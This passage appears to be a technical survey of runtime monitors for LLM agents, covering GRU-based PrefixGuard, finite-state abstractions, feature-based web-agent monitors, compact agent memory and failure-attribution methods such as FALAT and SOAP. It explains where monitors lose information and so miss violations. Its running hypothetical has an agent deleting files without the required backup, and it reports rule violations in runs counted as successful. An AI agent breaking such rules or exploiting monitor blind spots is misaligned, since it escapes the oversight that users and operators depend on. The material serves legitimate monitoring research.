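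Suppose every recorded run of a careful tidying agent goes check, backup, check, delete. Merging states by their last activity combines the two checks, so the model allows a run to start with "check, delete", which breaks the backup rule. No recorded run starts that way, so the program looks for a yes-or-no question that separates checks before the backup from checks after it.

Each of its questions tests a snapshot of the agent's current variables, so none can refer to the past directly. A question can check, for example, whether a counter exceeds some number, a flag is true or a list is empty. "Has the agent made more than zero backups?" works if the developer has chosen to record a backup counter. Without the counter, the snapshots before and after the backup may be identical, and then no question can tell them apart.

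The program picks questions by information gain, which measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the agent's next tool. In the earlier example of 400 checks, the careful agent deleted files after 70 of the 100 checks that followed a backup and after 30 of the other 300. Asking about the backup reduces the uncertainty about whether a deletion comes next from 0.81 bits to 0.57, a gain of 0.24 bits. For the careless agent, the gain is zero, so the program wouldn't track its backup.

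Some real agents may be closer to the careless one. Cho and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare what successful and failed runs did next from each coarse state. On SWE-agent the divergence averaged only 0.001, and adding features based on the difference didn't improve failure prediction. On the airline data it averaged 0.014, and similar features raised the AUROC from 0.625 to 0.777. So what agents do next can help show which states matter, but not on every dataset.

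An appendix by Koohestani and colleagues mentions a better target for the questions, namely whether the run later breaks the rule. Suppose the careless agent makes 100 checks before any backup or deletion, half of which lead to a violation, and 100 after a backup, none of which do. With this target, asking about the backup reduces the uncertainty from 0.81 bits to 0.5, which would justify tracking the backup. The prototype, however, uses the next tool as its target.

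A related weakness is that its anomaly score depends on how likely a tool's result is once the agent has chosen that tool, not on how likely the choice was. Deleting without a backup is an unusual choice, but its result is ordinary, so it could add almost nothing to the score.

The refinement loop is unfinished, so the test described earlier used only the initial states. There is no evidence yet on whether refinement can find a distant cause.

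### Memory learned from examples

A hidden Markov model assumes that each step depends on a state that the monitor can't observe. The monitor keeps a probability for each possible state s and updates it after every step xₜ:

bₜ(s′) ∝ P(xₜ | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s) bₜ₋₁(s).

For the tidying agent, the hidden states could be "backup exists" and "no backup". But the usual training method selects the states that best predict the activities, and with the careless agent, nothing in that criterion favors these two.

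A recurrent network replaces the probabilities with a list of numbers that it updates at each step. In a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, each number follows a rule of the form

hₜ = (1 − uₜ)hₜ₋₁ + uₜcₜ,

where c is a new value and u, the gate, controls how much of the old value to replace. If a backup sets h to 1 and u is exactly 0 at every later check, h stays at 1 forever. If u is 0.02 and c is 0, only 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45 remains after 40 checks. The network can therefore store a flag, but training has to find gates that keep it.

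A transformer instead keeps the steps in its window and, at each new step, computes how much weight to give each earlier one. It doesn't have to select at step 2 the information that will matter at step 42, but it needs more memory and computation as the run grows.

PrefixGuard, the monitor built by Huang and colleagues, uses a GRU. A fixed program extracts the action, tool, arguments, result and status of each step, converts them into word frequencies, and assigns the step a learned label. Training requires only the final outcome of each run. The researchers mark each prefix by whether the run ends in failure within a chosen number of further steps, and train the labels and the GRU together to predict these marks.

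They tested the GRU on four benchmarks, with runs from 17 agent systems and 39 language models. The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which reflects how well the scores rank failing prefixes above safe ones. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of failing prefixes, not a fixed 0.5. The GRU beat all four rival detectors in all 24 combinations of benchmark and warning horizon. Its average lead over the strongest rival ranged from 12.0 percentage points on TerminalBench to 21.9 on WebArena. With thresholds set for about 10% false alarms, it caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

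This is good evidence for learned monitors, but most of the lead doesn't come from memory. The strongest rival, an LSTM, also has a memory but received only the tool and status at each step. Huang and colleagues tested memory more directly by comparing their GRU with a simpler network that pools the step records and has no sequential state. Their GRU was at a slight disadvantage because it used learned labels instead of the full records, and a GRU given the full records scored a little higher. Adding that difference back gives a fairer estimate of memory's contribution.

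| Benchmark | GRU with learned labels, compared with no sequential state | GRU with full records, compared with no sequential state |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | +2.44 points | +2.80 points |
| SkillsBench | +0.51 | +1.88 |
| tau2-bench | −2.37 | +0.01 |
| TerminalBench | −1.78 | −0.52 |

With full records, sequential memory adds about one point on average. The same GRU beats the LSTM by 13.3 to 22.3 points, so the content of the steps seems to matter far more than their order. But these figures are averages over all failures, and if only a few failures have distant causes, even a perfect memory would hardly change the averages. The simpler network may also have had some access to the past. If it pools every step so far, it can detect that a backup happened, though not when.

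Huang and colleagues also turn the learned labels into a finite-state machine. Like Alergia, their program starts from a prefix tree and merges similar histories, but it compares how often the histories lead to failure and not what the agent does next. Two histories with n₁ and n₂ training examples can share a state if their failure rates differ by no more than about

1.36 × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

and if the same holds after every continuation that they share.

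This rule would work well for the careless tidying agent. Suppose the outcome labels follow the backup rule and the learned labels distinguish checks, backups and deletions. Half of the histories that contain only checks lead to a violation, compared with none of those where a backup comes first and all of those where a deletion comes first. These differences are large enough for the rule to separate the three kinds of history with about 30 examples of each. Further checks don't change the risk, so the rule merges longer histories into the same three states. Apart from a default state for unfamiliar moves, the result is the smallest sufficient machine, with the states "nothing yet", "protected" and "failed".

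On the real benchmarks, the machines averaged 5.0 to 32.3 states and kept 90.9% of the GRU's AUPRC. A learned monitor can therefore be about as small as the last-activity machines and still have states based on risk. It will still lose a distinction that appears only in rare histories. When two histories have only one example each, the allowed difference is greater than 1, so the program always merges them.

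The outcome labels also have to reflect the rules people care about. Huang and colleagues checked 359 retail customer-service runs against five rules about tool use. They found violations in 21 of the 265 runs the benchmark counted as successful, or about 8%. A monitor trained on the benchmark's labels would learn to treat those violations as harmless, however much memory it had.

### Counts up to the present step

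*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* uses a simpler kind of memory. After each step, its monitor computes 31 features of the run so far, such as how often the agent has repeated an action, looped or met an error. It also asks the agent's model several times what it intends to do, which action it would take and what it expects to change, and computes 18 more features from the disagreement between the answers. A logistic regression then estimates the risk.

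The labels are more precise than final outcomes. For each failed run, a language model looks for the first critical error that the agent never corrects. Prefixes before this error are labeled as on track, and later ones as heading for failure. In a check on 150 runs, the model placed the error within one step of the human label 80.0% of the time, and its labels for individual prefixes matched the human ones 89.8% of the time.

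These labels suit failures with distant causes fairly well. If an agent breaks an old instruction at step 42 and the run continues to step 60, the label changes at step 42. PrefixGuard's three-step horizon would mark only the last few steps of the run, because it depends on the time left in the run, not the time since the error.

The monitor was tested on 2,183 runs from two web benchmarks and five models. With both sets of features, its AUROC ranged from 0.654 to 0.846 and averaged about 0.75 on WebArena-Lite and 0.79 on Online Mind2Web. With only the features of the run, the averages were about 0.76 and 0.78, so the repeated questions added little for the extra computation they require. The monitor matched or beat the strongest earlier method in all 15 comparisons on Online Mind2Web and in 9 of 15 on WebArena-Lite, even though some of the earlier methods had access to the model's internal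 probabilities.

Like the backup flag, a running count of backups can separate the tidying agent's two runs if the monitor reads it at the moment of deletion. Converting the count into a rate would make the runs harder to tell apart, because one backup in 42 steps is a rate of only 2.4%, close to zero.

### Memory for acting and memory for judging

An agent also needs to remember things, so its own compact memory might seem like a natural input for a monitor. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, searched for the smallest memory that lets an agent keep succeeding. The memory is a short Python program that updates a state after each step:

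sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁),

where o is the latest observation and a is the previous action. The agent receives this state and the task instruction, but not the history. A language model proposes changes to the program, and the search keeps versions that use less text without reducing success too much.

The agent stays the same throughout. The programs are deterministic because a random error in one update could affect every later state, and the original history would no longer be there to correct it.

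The method works well for its purpose. The programs cut the average input to the agent by up to 71% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by up to 57% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Across ten families of tasks, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, but the 95% confidence interval (−1.8 to +5.3) includes no change and a small loss.

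But the programs have to preserve only task success. Chittepu and colleagues allow the agent's behaviour to change and its success rate to drop slightly. If the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks with its full history and the relative tolerance is 5%, a program that lowers success to 85.5% is still acceptable. The missing information might cause up to 4.5 extra failures in every 100 runs, and a monitor would need that information to detect them.

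A bigger problem arises when success doesn't depend on the rule. If the tidying agent's task is to free up disk space, it succeeds with or without a backup. The search would then favour a program that drops any record of backups, because that shortens the text. The same could happen with permissions, confidential files or anything else that the test of success doesn't cover.

The paper also considers a stricter standard, in which the agent must choose its actions with nearly the same probabilities as it would with the full history. Even requiring identical behaviour wouldn't solve the problem, because the careless tidying agent acts the same way whether or not a backup exists. A state that omits the backup therefore reproduces its behaviour perfectly, but a monitor using that state would still do no better than chance at judging its deletions.

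An agent can also avoid the need for memory in ways that a monitor can't. If it makes a fresh backup before every deletion, it never has to remember an old one. Once it has deleted the files, its next sensible action may be the same whether or not the deletion was acceptable, but the monitor's verdict still depends on what happened before the deletion. An agent may also remember the names of hundreds of files because its work requires them, and still not keep the one bit that a monitor for the backup rule needs.

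One advantage of the programs for monitoring is that people can read them. A designer can look for the line that discards a permission or a warning and change it. A designer could also run the same search with a different goal, keeping the programs whose states best separate acceptable runs from violations, though this would again require labelled violations.

### Reading the whole trace

A monitor that keeps the whole trace doesn't have to select what to store, but it still has to find the relevant steps. It can also take a lot of computation. If it rereads everything after each step, a run of 200 steps requires 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 step readings, compared with 200 for a recurrent network, which reads each step once.

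Huang and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to score 200 prefixes without training it on the task. Its AUPRC for failure within three steps ranged from 0.080 to 0.450 across the four benchmarks, no better than a simple anomaly detector that used only activity counts. The task is hard without training because the answer depends on when the run will end as well as whether it will fail. Still, the result shows that access to more text does not guarantee a better warning.

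Failure attribution is easier because the run has finished and is known to have failed, so the reader only has to find the decisive error. Even so, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* reports that in tests on Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs, the language model GPT-4o found the exact step in only 14.8% of automatically generated runs and 6.9% of hand-crafted ones when it read the whole trace at once. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would probably do better.

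Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, obtained better results by organising the search:

1. The program works out how the agents should solve the task. It uses the instructions, the agents' roles, the tools and the failed answer, but not the steps in between, which may repeat the agents' own mistaken assumptions.
2. It divides the trace into windows and describes each one at three levels: a broad summary, short notes on each step and the original text.
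3. It marks suspicious steps and labels the links between them. For example, one step may build on another, correct it or introduce a new error.
4. It keeps the three strongest candidates and judges whether correcting each one would have led to the right answer. It then checks the neighbouring steps.

At best, the program found the exact step in 46.0% of the generated runs and 29.1% of the hand-crafted ones. CHIEF, an earlier method that also traces causes, reached 37.3% and 17.0% with the same language models. The improvement is substantial, and 29.1% is far above chance in a run with dozens of steps. But the program still missed the exact step in most runs, even with the whole trace available. Some of these may be near misses, because even careful annotators can disagree by a few steps about where a failure began.

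The windows form a hierarchy in time. Rafi and colleagues summarise each window separately so that a step's position in a long text has less influence on the result, and they accept that each summary then contains limited context from other windows. For the tidying agent, a first window of ordinary checks and a later window in which the agent deletes old files as requested both look fine. The deletion looks suspicious only if the program's expectation of the task includes a backup, so the program in effect has to write the missing rule itself before it reads the steps. Because it also keeps the original text, it can go back and look for the backup, which a monitor with only summaries might be unable to do.

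Later steps can also distract from the cause. A wrong argument to a tool may look plausible, while the failed retries that follow look much worse. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* addresses this with SOAP, a method that gives each step an error score S and then adds part of the scores of the steps that depend on it:

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ.

Here B is a weighted average of the later scores, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much those scores count. The weights come from a language model's attention, which serves as a rough measure of how much each later step draws on the earlier one.

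Suppose a wrong argument and a harmless search both score 0.4, a failed retry scores 0.9, and a routine check scores 0.1. The retry draws 80% on the wrong argument and 20% on the search, while the check draws 20% on the wrong argument and 80% on the search. B is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for the wrong argument and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the search. If γ = 1 and no later step depends on the retry, the final scores are 1.14 for the wrong argument, 0.9 for the retry and 0.66 for the search. The method therefore ranks the wrong argument, which caused the failure, above the retry, which is its most visible symptom.

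SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of the generated runs and 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for FALAT, because the researchers tested SOAP on only half of each collection, including just 29 hand-crafted runs. On a different set of long runs from Magentic-One, SOAP scored 23.2%, while a rival method that used GPT-4o scored 28.3%.

The correction helps only if the early mistake leads to later steps that look wrong. The tidying agent's deletion succeeds without a backup, and the checks after it are normal, so there may be no high score to pass back. A reader of the whole trace would probably do better with a narrow question such as "Did a backup come before this deletion?" than with "Which step was decisive?", because it would need to find one step rather than weigh them all. But a person or program would first have to identify backups as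 something to check.
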